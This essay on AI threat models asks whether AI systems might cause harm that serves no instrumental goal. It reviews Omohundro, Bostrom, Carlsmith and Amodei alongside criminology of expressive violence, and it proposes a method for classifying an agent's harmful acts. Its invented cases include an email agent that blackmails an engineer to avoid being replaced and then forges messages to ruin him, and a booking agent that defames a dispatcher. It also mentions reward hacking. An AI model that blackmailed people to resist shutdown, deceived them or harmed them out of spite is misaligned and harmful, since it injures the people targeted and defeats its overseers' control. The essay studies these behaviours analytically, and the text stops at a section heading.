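# Threat models for AI harms that serve no instrumental goal

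## The standard argument about AI harm and the terms it uses

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, under what conditions, and how severe the harm would be. Security engineers write them for banks and power stations, and AI safety researchers write them for AI systems. Most threat models for advanced AI describe a system that pursues a goal and harms people in the process. Harm that doesn't help the system achieve any goal has received much less attention.

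Suppose an AI system that manages a company's email learns from it that an engineer will replace the system next week and that the engineer is having an affair. The system threatens to tell the engineer's spouse unless the replacement stops. The threat is harmful, but it serves a purpose, because the system stays in service if the threat works. Now suppose instead that the replacement is final. No one will trace what the system does in its last hour, so its actions can't serve as a warning to others. The system still sends the engineer's colleagues forged messages that end the engineer's career, even though this doesn't advance any further goal it might have.

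The usual vocabulary separates the two cases by asking what each act is for. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to get something else. A terminal goal, which many writers call a final goal, is something the agent wants for its own sake. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), describes a final goal as one to which the agent tailors everything else it does. In the blackmail case, the threat serves the goal of staying in service, and staying in service presumably serves whatever work the system is there to do. The engineer's fear is two steps away from anything the system wants for its own sake. With the forged messages there is no such chain to follow, or at least no obvious one. (Criminologists draw a related line between instrumental and expressive violence.)

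"Want" and "goal" do not imply feelings here. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) counts a system as having objectives as long as it behaves enough like a planner for people to predict its behavior by treating it as one.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still cause harm. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, he applied the idea to a seemingly harmless machine, a robot that plays chess.

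He starts by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks or theorem provers. If a system's goal is to play good chess, being switched off would end its play, so any action that allows this scores very low by its own measure, and it will act to prevent a shutdown. It would also stop playing chess if someone rewrote its goal, so it has a reason to guard the goal. Faster algorithms would improve its future play, which gives it a reason to improve itself. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, and the system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

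No step in this argument relies on fear, ambition or dislike. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives", but he meant only that they will be present unless designers counteract them. His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the self-preservation argument to a single conditional about chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its name. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

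- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, since a future self with other goals would work for something else;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions;
- better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants;
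- resources, which can serve nearly any project.

The argument may also apply to agents with modest goals. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as doing so didn't require it to give up anything it values. He also qualifies the thesis in several places. A software agent that can copy itself may care little about preserving any single copy, and an agent among rivals of similar strength may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort.

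The argument has some experimental support, though only from a simple simulation. Carlsmith cites a hide-and-seek game in which OpenAI rewarded one team of simulated agents only for staying out of sight and the other only for seeing them. Both teams learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, though doing so earned no reward in itself. Carlsmith concedes that it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and that nobody was trying to train the behavior out of them.

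In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, with an exception that matters for harm without payoff. An agent in a conflict may benefit from giving itself a desire for retribution, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and letting its opponents see that it has done so. The desire deters them because it is real. If deterrence fails, the agent retaliates at a loss, and an observer who saw only the retaliation would think it was pointless revenge. A preference for hurting someone can therefore be terminal when the agent acts on it and still have a strategic origin.

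### Any intelligence, almost any goal

Instrumental convergence concerns means. Bostrom's claim about ends is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a very capable system need not be wise or kind. A superintelligent system's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever. He thinks such a system would be easier to build than one with human values. He allows a few weak limits. A very simple mind may lack the memory for very complex motives, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

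The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, and it leaves open how likely any given goal is. If a capable system could have any final goal, it could have a malicious one, such as making one particular engineer miserable. A writer who expects AI to be indifferent rather than cruel therefore needs some further reason to think cruel goals are unlikely.

### The power-seeking argument

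Put the two theses together and a worry follows. A capable system may have a goal that people would not endorse, and whatever that goal is, power will probably help. Carlsmith, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned this into an argument with six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
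2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way, and together they will do very large damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
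6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence to link having the wrong objectives to seeking power. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that this link is strong enough to support the argument's conclusion of catastrophe. Much of the field still accepts the instrumental convergence thesis itself. For example, Willem Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats it as the base of a "standard model" that later research extends.

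Carlsmith sets aside cases in which an AI system causes harm without trying to gain more control or to stop anyone from correcting it. In his example, a system that runs an electrical grid has a flaw in its objectives and sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly. Harm from such systems, he writes, is "more easily limited by the power they already have", and people have a good chance to notice it and step in. The system that forges the messages belongs in the same category, because it uses the access it already has and doesn't try to get more.

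### Why the tradition expects indifference

The power-seeking argument does not require an AI system to hate people. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) make this point in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice". They describe the robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. They think the more likely danger is that an AI system may have other uses for the scarce resources, such as energy, that people need to live.

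The argument has hardly changed since. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, adds that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, an explainer for newcomers, states most plainly that the worry is not that AI will value human downfall "for its own sake".

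This view rests partly on a claim about where hatred comes from. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, lead author of the 2010 paper. The covers of old pulp magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if the alien would share the artist's attraction to human women. Bostrom argues that people make the same mistake when they expect a machine to have human passions. A real alien would at least have evolved, and one from a social species might well resent free-riders, but an artificial mind need not care about such things at all. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, extends this to the lust for power, arguing that there is no reason to expect it in AI systems because they don't share humanity's evolutionary history.

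Another argument is that malice is a fairly specific goal among the many an AI could have. It has to be about people and count their suffering as a gain. Other possible goals, such as calculating digits of pi or counting grains of sand, have nothing to do with people. Indifference would also be dangerous enough that a writer who wants to warn about AI doesn't need to assume anything worse.

Bostrom acknowledged a limit to the argument from evolution. A digital mind made directly from a human template, for instance by emulating a particular brain, might inherit the human's motives. Language models are not brain emulations, but they are first trained on an enormous quantity of human writing. Omohundro and Bostrom both wrote years before the first modern chatbots.

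### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text, mostly written by people, through the network and have it guess the next word or piece of a word. After each round of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation a little more probable. To guess well, the network has to learn grammar and facts, as well as how an angry letter continues and what a jilted character in a novel does next. After pretraining, it can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it isn't yet much use as an assistant.

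Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use reinforcement learning from human feedback as their model of this process in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. People judge the model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and the model learns to produce answers that the function scores highly. Users then interact with a persona, a polite and helpful character that the model simulates.

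Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. No person has to rate each attempt, so the model can practise on an enormous scale. But the score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can learn to score well by exploiting a flaw in the measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Ngo and colleagues cite a case in which human judges rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked like it was grasping the ball. They argue that this kind of training could give much more capable systems the wrong goals and, with them, reasons to seek power. This applies the standard argument to language models and keeps its emphasis on instrumental harm.

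Developers rely on red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, to find bad behaviour before users do. Testers may write hostile prompts, or they may build a fake company with a compromising inbox, much like the engineer's, and watch what the model does with it. The written result is called a red-team record. Developers publish some of this material in a system card, a document released alongside a model that describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what went wrong. A system card can report that a model sent a threat, but any explanation of why it did so is usually an inference.

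### Where harm without payoff could come from

AI harm that serves no instrumental goal has three candidate sources. The first is imitation. Human writing is full of revenge and cruelty, and a model trained on it might reproduce them in situations like those in the text. The second is competition. Rewarding a system for doing better than its rivals, in training or deployment, might favour spite, which is a terminal preference (at least under some conditions) for frustrating what others want. The third is narrow training or faulty reward. A model trained on one bad task might behave badly in many others, or developers might use a measure that happens to score cruel behaviour highly.

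## Classifying a harmful act by its motive

Anyone tracing a harmful act to imitation, competition or faulty training must first decide whether it served a further goal. Psychologists and criminologists have had the same problem with human violence since the 1960s. A robber who punches a shopkeeper to get at the till may do the same damage as a man who punches his neighbour in a rage, but the punches have different purposes.

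### Instrumental and expressive violence

Vellani, Kaufer and Army (2024), in *A Refined Violent Crime Typology*, trace the distinction between instrumental and expressive violence to a 1964 article by the psychologist Seymour Feshbach. Instrumental violence serves an external goal, such as money. Expressive violence comes from an emotional reaction such as anger, and its main purpose is to hurt the victim. Ramirez (2009), in *Some dychotomous classifications of aggression according to its function*, describes the article a little differently, as separating a "drive to hit", which presumably follows a frustration, from a learned drive to hurt somebody. The drive to hurt requires a victim, whereas someone might satisfy the drive to hit by kicking a door.

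Expressive harm is harm that vents or displays a state such as anger, or harm whose ultimate aim is the victim's suffering. Instrumental harm is a means to some further end.

The same act can be instrumental or expressive, depending on its motive. Ramirez reports a survey of basketball players by Wann and colleagues, in which about a third said they would consider breaking an opposing player's or coach's leg to keep that person out of a championship game, which is instrumental aggression. Only 13 or 14 percent would consider doing it as hostile, or expressive, aggression.

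The sociologist Donald Black drew a related distinction in 1983 between predatory violence, which exploits the victim, and moralistic violence, which grows out of a conflict. In *Typologizing violence*, Jensen (2002) defends Black's version and argues that an explanatory typology should be powerful, theoretical, general and parsimonious. Splitting violence into two kinds is only worthwhile if the split helps to explain or predict something.

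### Whether expressive crime is harder to deter

In 1967 the criminologist William Chambliss used the distinction to predict which crimes punishment would deter. He concluded that the legal system may be working badly, because it gives the harshest punishments to the people and crimes that are hardest to deter and the mildest to those easiest to deter.

*Deterrence of Crime*, an early-1970s monograph by Thomas and Williams, summarizes Chambliss's reasoning. A crime is instrumental if it is mainly a means to an end, as most property crime seems to be, and expressive if it is an end in itself, as crimes of passion often are. Chambliss also sorted offenders into two levels of commitment to crime as a way of life. He concluded that, at either level, punishment was more likely to deter instrumental crimes than expressive ones.

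Thomas and Williams changed how the second half of this scheme, commitment, is judged. Chambliss had rated most murderers' commitment as low because they are not career criminals. Thomas and Williams thought commitment depends on how attached a person is to the particular act, compared with the alternatives, and how much the act is part of the person's idea of who they are. On that measure, many murderers are highly committed to using violence in certain situations.

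Thomas and Williams had no data on commitment, so they tested only the link between expressiveness and deterrence. They asked 100 undergraduates and some of their colleagues to judge how expressive six crimes were: homicide, aggravated assault, sex offences, car theft, robbery and burglary. They then used four earlier studies to measure how closely the rate of each crime followed the chance of going to prison for it. In three of the four, the more expressive crimes were harder to deter, with rank correlations of -0.76, -0.64 and -0.64. In the fourth the correlation was -0.04, which Thomas and Williams attributed to that study's statistics. The test gives Chambliss slight support at best, because each figure is based on only five or six crimes, and correlations of this size often turn up by chance in so small a set.

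The usual explanation for Chambliss's claim is also incomplete, because it covers only impulsive crimes and he defined expressive crime by its purpose. As Vellani and colleagues report it, the explanation is that an offender who acts on emotion, on the spur of the moment, doesn't weigh risks against benefits. That may well be true of a bar fight. But someone who spends a year planning revenge also acts for the sake of the victim's suffering, and may think very carefully about the risk of prison.

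### Reading motive from a crime scene

Detectives often don't know what a killer wanted, so researchers have tried to infer it from what the killer did. Salfati (2000), in *Nature of Expressiveness and Instrumentality in Homicide*, analysed 247 solved British homicides, each with one offender and one victim. She used smallest space analysis, which plots crime scene features as points and places them close together if they tend to occur in the same cases. If the distinction between expressive and instrumental homicides is real, the two kinds of features should gather in separate regions of the plot. They largely did, although a substantial share of the scenes had about as many features of one kind as of the other.

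By 2017, studies in several countries had supported the division between instrumental and expressive homicides, and many had found smaller themes within each category. *Classifying homicide offenders and predicting their characteristics from crime scene behavior* found one instrumental theme and two expressive ones in the files of 502 Finnish homicides. *An Analysis of Crime Scene Behavior in Korean Homicide* found four themes in 487 cases, including "overkill-blood" and "impulsive", and concluded that they fitted the same division. Researchers hope that evidence from a crime scene will help detectives decide which suspects to look at first.

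These studies are good evidence that certain features of killings occur together, but weaker evidence about what any killer wanted, because researchers decide which features count as expressive. *Investigating the nature of expressiveness in stranger, acquaintance and intrafamilial homicides* examined whether six features, among them excessive wounding and injuries to the face, would form a scale of expressiveness. Including excessive wounding is easy to understand, because extra wounds don't help a killer who only wants to rob the victim. It is odder that some researchers count hiding the body as expressive, when a killer might do that simply to avoid arrest.

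### The case against the dichotomy

In 2001 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued that the distinction between hostile and instrumental aggression in humans was no longer useful and that their colleagues should give it "a dignified death". In the traditional view, as they describe it, hostile aggression is angry and impulsive, and the aggressor's goal is to hurt someone, while instrumental aggression is premeditated and the harm is a means to some other goal.

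They had two main objections to the dichotomy between hostile and instrumental motives. The first was that it confuses motive with a way of thinking. It assumes that hostile motives go with automatic thought, which is quick and needs little effort, and that instrumental motives go with controlled thought, which is slow and deliberate. Planned revenge doesn't fit this assumption, and neither does an experienced pickpocket who takes a wallet almost by reflex. The second objection was that people often have several motives at once, and the dichotomy has no category for an act that serves two of them.

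A year later, Anderson and Bushman (2002) proposed a fix in *Human Aggression*. They define aggression as behaviour towards another person with the immediate intent to cause harm, where the aggressor believes that the behaviour will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. This excludes accidents, as well as painful dental procedures, because the dentist doesn't believe that the patient wants to avoid the treatment.

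They then separate two levels of goal. A proximate goal is what an act immediately aims at, and an ultimate goal is what the act is finally for. Robbery and physical assault are both aggression because the robber and the attacker both intend harm as a proximate goal. Their ultimate goals typically differ, since the robber mostly wants profit and the attacker mostly wants to cause harm. The repaired version requires no assumption about how angry the aggressor was or how long the planning took. It also allows for mixed motives, because one proximate goal can serve several ultimate ones. Vellani and colleagues mention robberies that follow an assault meant to humiliate the victim, in which the robber presumably wants both the money and the humiliation.

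Some researchers think the older division is still useful. In *Similarities and differences in impulsive/premeditated and reactive/proactive bimodal classifications of aggression*, Babcock, Tharp and colleagues (2014) cite Fontaine among those who defend it on the ground that the two kinds of aggression have different emotional, cognitive and behavioural causes and consequences. Clinicians also have reason to distinguish the two groups, because they may need different treatment. Impulsively violent offenders tend to respond better than premeditated ones to antipsychotic drugs and anger management, while premeditated offenders may gain more from therapy that works on their beliefs.

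The problem of mixed motives may also be smaller than Bushman and Anderson suggested. In *Severity and Frequency of Reactive and Instrumental Violent Offending*, Tapscott, Hancock and Hoaken (2012) used the official files of 71 violent men to class 79 percent of their violent offences as purely reactive or purely instrumental, leaving about a fifth that fit neither category. Men who committed more of one kind tended to commit fewer of the other, and the reactive offences were more severe. However, official files are summaries of crimes and may well leave out a second motive.

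Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Babcock and colleagues note that Bushman and Anderson criticized the distinction between hostile and instrumental aggression, and that the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz responded with a discussion of impulsive aggression. Researchers often treat "hostile", "reactive", "impulsive" and "expressive" as synonyms. When Babcock and colleagues compared studies that used two of the main classifications, they found a fairly good match between reactive and impulsive aggression and a poorer one between proactive and premeditated aggression.

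The repaired version is the better choice for a threat model. Fontaine's side has a reasonable case that anger, haste and provocation often occur together in people and that grouping them is useful in a clinic. But this gives no reason to expect them to occur together in a machine, and the question about ultimate goals doesn't require that they do.

### Whether hostile acts have a payoff after all

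A different objection would leave almost nothing in the expressive category. The social psychologist James Tedeschi and the sociologist Richard Felson argued in 1994 that people use violence to influence others, and that they choose it by weighing the likely rewards and costs. In Vellani and colleagues' summary, a person in a dispute harms an opponent to deter further offenses, to get retribution or justice, or to raise their own status by lowering the opponent's. On this view, even a drunken brawl is instrumental. Felson extends the idea in *Violence, crime, and violent crime*, arguing that doing harm and breaking rules are both instrumental and can be explained by a bounded form of rational choice, in which people choose sensibly within the limits of what they know and have time to consider. Anderson and Bushman accept part of this, agreeing that hostile aggression might have a rational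 goal, such as discouraging later provocations.

If Tedeschi and Felson are right about every case, a threat model doesn't need a separate category of expressive harm. Of their three motives, deterrence and status are ordinary payoffs. They depend on what the opponent or an audience does next, so a person who wants only these has no reason to attack when nobody will ever find out. But someone motivated by justice, who wants a wrongdoer to suffer because the wrongdoer deserves it, has that suffering as an ultimate aim, whatever the principle behind it. Counting the suffering as a reward called "justice" relabels the act as instrumental without changing its aim.

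There is also a risk of confusing what someone wants with the reason people came to want it. People like sugar, and evolution probably favoured the liking because sweet food supplies energy. Someone who eats a cake isn't usually trying to get energy, and may be trying to avoid it. Revenge may work in the same way. Perhaps people who reliably hit back suffered fewer attacks, and a taste for hitting back spread for that reason. Deterrence would then be the function of the taste, and the avenger would still want the enemy to suffer. (The vocabulary makes the confusion easy, since biologists use "ultimate cause" for the function that selection favoured, and Anderson and Bushman use "ultimate goal" for what the person wants now.)

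Motives for retaliation are easier to tell apart when harming the enemy no longer serves a further goal. Someone who retaliates only as a deterrent should lose interest once the enemy is dying and there are no witnesses, while someone who wants revenge for its own sake might go ahead. So even if Tedeschi and Felson are right about the origins of much human violence, they may be wrong about what some violent people want.

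### What carries over to an AI system

The distinction between an act's immediate and ultimate goals is the part of this research that applies best to AI systems, provided they behave like planners. The idea of mixed motives also applies, since one message can serve two goals. So does the practice of inferring motive from behaviour, as detectives must at a crime scene.

Bodily arousal can't help classify a language model's motives. Ramirez describes hostile aggression as a state of marked bodily overarousal and instrumental aggression as a state of underarousal. Researchers can measure arousal in people on the skin or by heart rate, but a model has no nervous system to measure. Speed is also a poor guide to a model's motives. Careful planning takes people time, so a blow that lands two seconds after an insult was probably impulsive, but a model can write a detailed plan in those two seconds.

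Whether an AI system feels anger is harder to settle. Ramirez treats anger as always present in hostile aggression. A model's furious sentences show that it has learned how fury reads, but not whether it feels anything, and a threat model can leave that question open. An AI system can do expressive harm in the sense that matters here if it displays anger in a way that injures someone, or pursues a person's suffering for its own sake, whether or not it feels anything.

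Third, a language model may lack a stable self. Thomas and Williams tied commitment to an offender's idea of who they are, and courts and psychologists look at a person's history because people usually stay much the same from one day to the next. A language model can simulate different personas in different conversations, and a company may run thousands of copies at once. A spiteful act by one copy is some evidence about the others, but much weaker evidence than an assault is about the person who committed it. It is safer to classify the act first and require separate evidence for any claim about the whole system.

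Chambliss's claim about deterrence is usually explained by emotion crowding out calculation, which has no obvious counterpart in a machine. A narrower version of the claim still applies, because systems with different motives need different safeguards even if they are equally calm and calculating. If a system makes threats only to avoid being replaced, its operators can remove the motive by guaranteeing that they won't replace it, provided that it believes them. The same guarantee would not remove the motive of a system that threatens a particular person to make them suffer.

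### A procedure for classifying the act

Someone who has to classify an act by an AI system can work through three questions.

1. What did the act immediately aim at? If it aimed at something other than harm, and someone got hurt along the way, the harm was a side effect.
2. What was the act finally for? If hurting the victim was a way to get something else, the harm was instrumental. If the explanation stops at the victim's suffering, or at the display of something like anger, it was expressive.
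3. What had training rewarded? The answer helps to explain where the behaviour came from. It belongs in a separate entry, because it doesn't settle what the system was trying to do this time.

The first two questions sort harmful acts into five groups.

| Verdict | Immediate aim | Final aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Something other than harm | Any | A system that runs an electrical grid saves power for one town and leaves another in the dark |
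| Instrumental harm | Harm or fear | Something that the harm helps to get | An email agent threatens an engineer so that it can stay in service |
| Expressive harm | Harm or a hostile display | The victim's suffering, or nothing beyond the display | The agent ruins the engineer's career after the replacement is final and no one will trace the act |
| Mixed | Harm or fear | Both a further payoff and the victim's suffering | The agent makes a threat that would work, and adds cruelty that the threat didn't need |
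| No aim | None | None | The agent confuses two people with the same surname and sends one of them the other's medical file |

The last group has a precedent in research on people. Babcock and colleagues recount that the psychologist Ernest Barratt originally divided aggression into impulsive, premeditated and medically related types. The third type covered aggression that resulted from, for example, a head injury. Researchers later stopped treating it as a separate type and controlled for it as a confound in studies of the other two. The equivalents in AI systems include misreading instructions, losing track of a long task, repeating a failed step many times and producing incoherent text. Such malfunctions can do serious damage even though nothing the system did was aimed at causing it.

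To distinguish error from deliberate harm, a reviewer can check whether the steps of the act fit together and whether the system adjusted them so that the harm would still occur. An agent that deletes a customer's files because it misread a folder name will not usually look for the backups. If it looks for them and gets around the password, error becomes a much less likely explanation. It is best to make this check early, because a malfunctioning system can look malicious: it may cause excessive damage, continue for too long and ignore the consequences.

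Some acts are borderline cases between expressive displays and acts with no aim. Anderson and Bushman describe scripts, which are learned sequences of what usually happens in a situation and how to act in it. A script for insults may include retaliation when a person is very angry, and someone who has rehearsed it often can follow it with very little thought. A model might likewise answer an insult with a cruel reply because that is how such exchanges usually go. The reply is coherent and fits its target, so it isn't a malfunction. It may also have no further goal, not even to cause the target pain. It counts as expressive because it displays hostility, but a reviewer should note that there is no evidence of anything more than a display.

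The question about training should be treated separately because the same reward can produce different motives. Suppose a developer trains an agent in repeated negotiations, in which opponents back down if the agent has punished them before. The trained agent may punish because it predicts that opponents will back down, or because it has acquired spite towards people who cross it. Its score in training would be the same either way. Outside training, the first agent should stop punishing when there is nobody left to influence, but the second may continue. The second agent is similar to Shulman's, except that it acquires its desire for retribution through training instead of giving itself that desire.

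The reverse mistake is to classify cruelty as non-instrumental because training rewarded it directly. A measure used in training might happen to give cruel messages high scores, and a system might learn to write them only as a means to a high score, which would make its cruelty instrumental.

### Signs to look for

No one can observe an ultimate goal directly, so a reviewer has to infer it from signs. Four signs are useful, but each has other possible explanations.

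- The harm goes beyond what the goal needed. This is the counterpart of excessive wounding at a crime scene. A system that wants a password has no use for the victim's humiliation once it has the password. But extra harm may be a warning to others, or the system may have misjudged how much pressure it needed.
- The system carries on after it has reached the goal, or after the goal is out of reach. An instrumental act should end when it can no longer help. The alternative explanations are that the system doesn't know the matter is settled, that it has got stuck in a loop, or that it is protecting a reputation for carrying out threats.
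- The system takes little account of cost. Ramirez treats attention to consequences as a feature of instrumental aggression and its absence as a feature of hostile aggression. For an AI system, the relevant costs are losses by its own measure, such as a missed deadline, a wasted budget or a greater chance of shutdown. If the system doesn't know about a cost, or has no reason to mind it, ignoring it tells the reviewer nothing.
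- The system chooses its target by provocation. Vellani and colleagues note that a predatory offender who can't reach one target will usually accept another, whereas targeted violence focuses on a particular victim. An agent that harms the person who insulted it, and leaves alone someone who stands in its way just as much, looks more like the second. The sign is weak when the person who gave the insult is also the main obstacle.

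Concealment makes blind rage a less likely motive, because someone who hides is thinking about consequences. Vellani and colleagues describe a Texas civil case in which security experts on opposing sides agreed that security measures cannot deter some criminals. The factors for judging who can be deterred included whether the crime was premeditated, whether bystanders were present, and how hard the offender tried to hide their identity. Concealment is not evidence against spite, though, because a spiteful system that wants to keep hurting people has reason to avoid detection.

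A single sign proves little, but several together are more persuasive, especially if each would need a different alternative explanation. If one explanation based on reputation accounts for all four signs, the reviewer should take it seriously.

### An invented case

Suppose a furniture company uses an AI agent to hire lorries for 40 loads on Friday within a fixed budget. A dispatcher at a haulage firm agrees a price, then backs out and calls the agent a useless bot. The agent threatens to post a bad review on the online exchange where hauliers find work, and the dispatcher restores the price. Twenty minutes later, with all 40 loads booked, the agent posts the review anyway. It then writes privately to six of the firm's other customers and tells them, falsely, that the dispatcher drinks at work. While writing these messages, it stops tracking the loads, and two arrive late. That same morning,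 a second haulier had also backed out of a price, but politely, and the agent had booked someone else.

Error is a poor explanation because the agent named the right person, looked up the firm's customers and invented an accusation likely to worry them.

The threat was instrumental, because the agent was trying to get the lorries by making the dispatcher afraid of losing business. The agent already had the lorries when it posted the review, so the review is harder to classify. Other hauliers read the exchange, though, and may offer better prices next week to an agent that carries out its threats. Deterrence and revenge would both explain the review, and the agent may have wanted both.

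The private messages, by contrast, had little value as a warning because other hauliers were unlikely to see them. They added a false accusation to a dispute about money, came after the agent had what it needed, and made two loads late, which counts against the agent by its own measure. They also hurt the person who had insulted the agent, while the polite haulier, who had caused much the same trouble, went unpunished. All four signs are present, so expressive harm is the best available explanation.

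Suppose the developer's records show that it trained the agent on simulated negotiations with the same opponents over many rounds and scored it only on price. Carrying out threats would have improved its score. This training makes the review less surprising and suggests how the agent might have picked up a habit of punishing people. It doesn't show whether the agent was thinking about next week's prices when it wrote to the customers, or had come to want the dispatcher to suffer.

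In this episode the threat was instrumental, the review could have been instrumental, expressive or both, and the messages were probably expressive. A reviewer should also write down what evidence would change this verdict. The messages would look much more like deterrence if the agent had written in its working notes that the customers would pass the story on to other hauliers. Deterrence would become hard to believe if the agent sent similar messages in a test where it knew it was in its last negotiation. Meanwhile, the company would be unwise to rely on one remedy, because barring the agent from the exchange would take away its threat and its review but leave it free to write to the customers.

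## Checking whether the power-seeking argument already covers the harm

The furniture company's agent gained nothing by writing to the dispatcher's customers and needed no new access to do it. A threat model based on the power-seeking argument would have given the company little reason to look for those messages. That may be a flaw in the argument, or the argument may cover such cases in a way that isn't obvious.

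### Amodei's argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei makes the fullest recent case for a gap. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rejects two opposite positions. One is that AI systems can't become dangerous because developers train them to follow instructions. He thinks that deception, blackmail and cheating in tests have already refuted this. The other is that training will inevitably produce power-seeking. On that view, a model that practises many different tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs, learns that power helps with nearly all of them and applies the lesson in the real world.

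Amodei objects that this second position treats a story about incentives as proof. It assumes that a model has one narrow goal and chooses every action by working out what would serve it. He thinks Anthropic's research points to a more complicated picture, in which models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, and post-training seems to select among these motivations, or personas, more than it creates a new goal. Post-training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its own methods and discover that power would help.

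He still thinks models could be dangerous. They develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and he expects some to be persistent and some to be destructive, at first to individuals and later perhaps to humanity. A model might rebel because it has read so many stories in which AI systems rebel. It might decide that people deserve extermination for eating animals, or that it is inside a video game and wins by killing the other players. Or it might develop a personality that people would call paranoid, violent or unstable if a human had it. "None of these are power-seeking, exactly," he writes. He thinks even a hunger for power could be a persona, since some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve.

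Amodei compares the risk to human behavior. Nearly everyone is taught not to hurt others, but a few people do terrible harm anyway because of a grievance, mistreatment or something unusual in the brain. A model could turn out to be a much more powerful version of such a person.

Only some of Amodei's examples describe expressive harm. The model that thinks it is in a video game kills to win, so its violence is instrumental and rests on a false belief. The one that condemns people for eating animals comes closer, because it may want punishment as an end in itself. The violent persona is the clearest case. Amodei offers all of these as possibilities and gives no probabilities, so his argument shows only that serious harm could arise without power-seeking. Whether models have such motives depends on what they learn from human writing.

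### Messy agents and human atrocities

A related argument starts from Carlsmith's later distinction between "clean" and "messy" agents. A clean agent applies the same general reasoning to its goal in every situation, while a messy one relies on habits and shortcuts that suit particular situations and may conflict. People are fairly messy. For example, someone may work for years to get rich and then give up half the money in a divorce.

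Genocides suggest that messy agents can do enormous harm. The Holocaust took years of careful administration, and its victims posed no threat to the people who murdered them. The Khmer Rouge forced city dwellers to grow rice, which most of them didn't know how to do, and about a quarter of Cambodians died under its rule. In both cases, the people in charge were able to organise the killing, but it served no rational goal. An AI agent might also be able to carry out a long plan but be so muddled that the plan is pointless.

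This comparison is better evidence about false beliefs than about harm that serves no instrumental goal. Many perpetrators were convinced that their victims were dangerous, so to them the killing had a purpose. Both regimes also took as much power as they could get. The comparison does show that being good at planning doesn't guarantee sensible aims, which matters for some of the replies to Amodei.

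### The argument never ruled malice out

A defender of the power-seeking argument can reply that it is compatible with malice, since the orthogonality thesis already allows for malicious final goals. On this view, researchers may have paid too little attention to malicious systems, but the theory has no gap.

This is logically correct, and the original theory even has room for something like Amodei's route. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent system will want: from the goals its designers chose, from the motives it inherits from a human template, and from convergent instrumental reasons. The last method is attractive because it works even when nobody knows the system's final goals, but for the same reason it can't reveal a malicious one. A threat model that relies on it alone will include theft of resources and resistance to shutdown but leave out cruelty, even if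 the system is cruel.

Some of Amodei's critics also deny that the argument assumes a single narrow goal. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who says he used a system that wants only paperclips because its mechanics are easier to describe. Yudkowsky says the results would be exactly the same if the system wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things. That seems right about whether the system would take resources that people need. But if one of the hundred things is that people suffer, the results would be very different for those people.

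So the reply is right that harm without payoff doesn't refute the theory. But it doesn't help someone write a threat model, because a threat model is supposed to direct attention, and anyone who makes the reply admits that attention to these harms has been missing.

### A spiteful system would want power too

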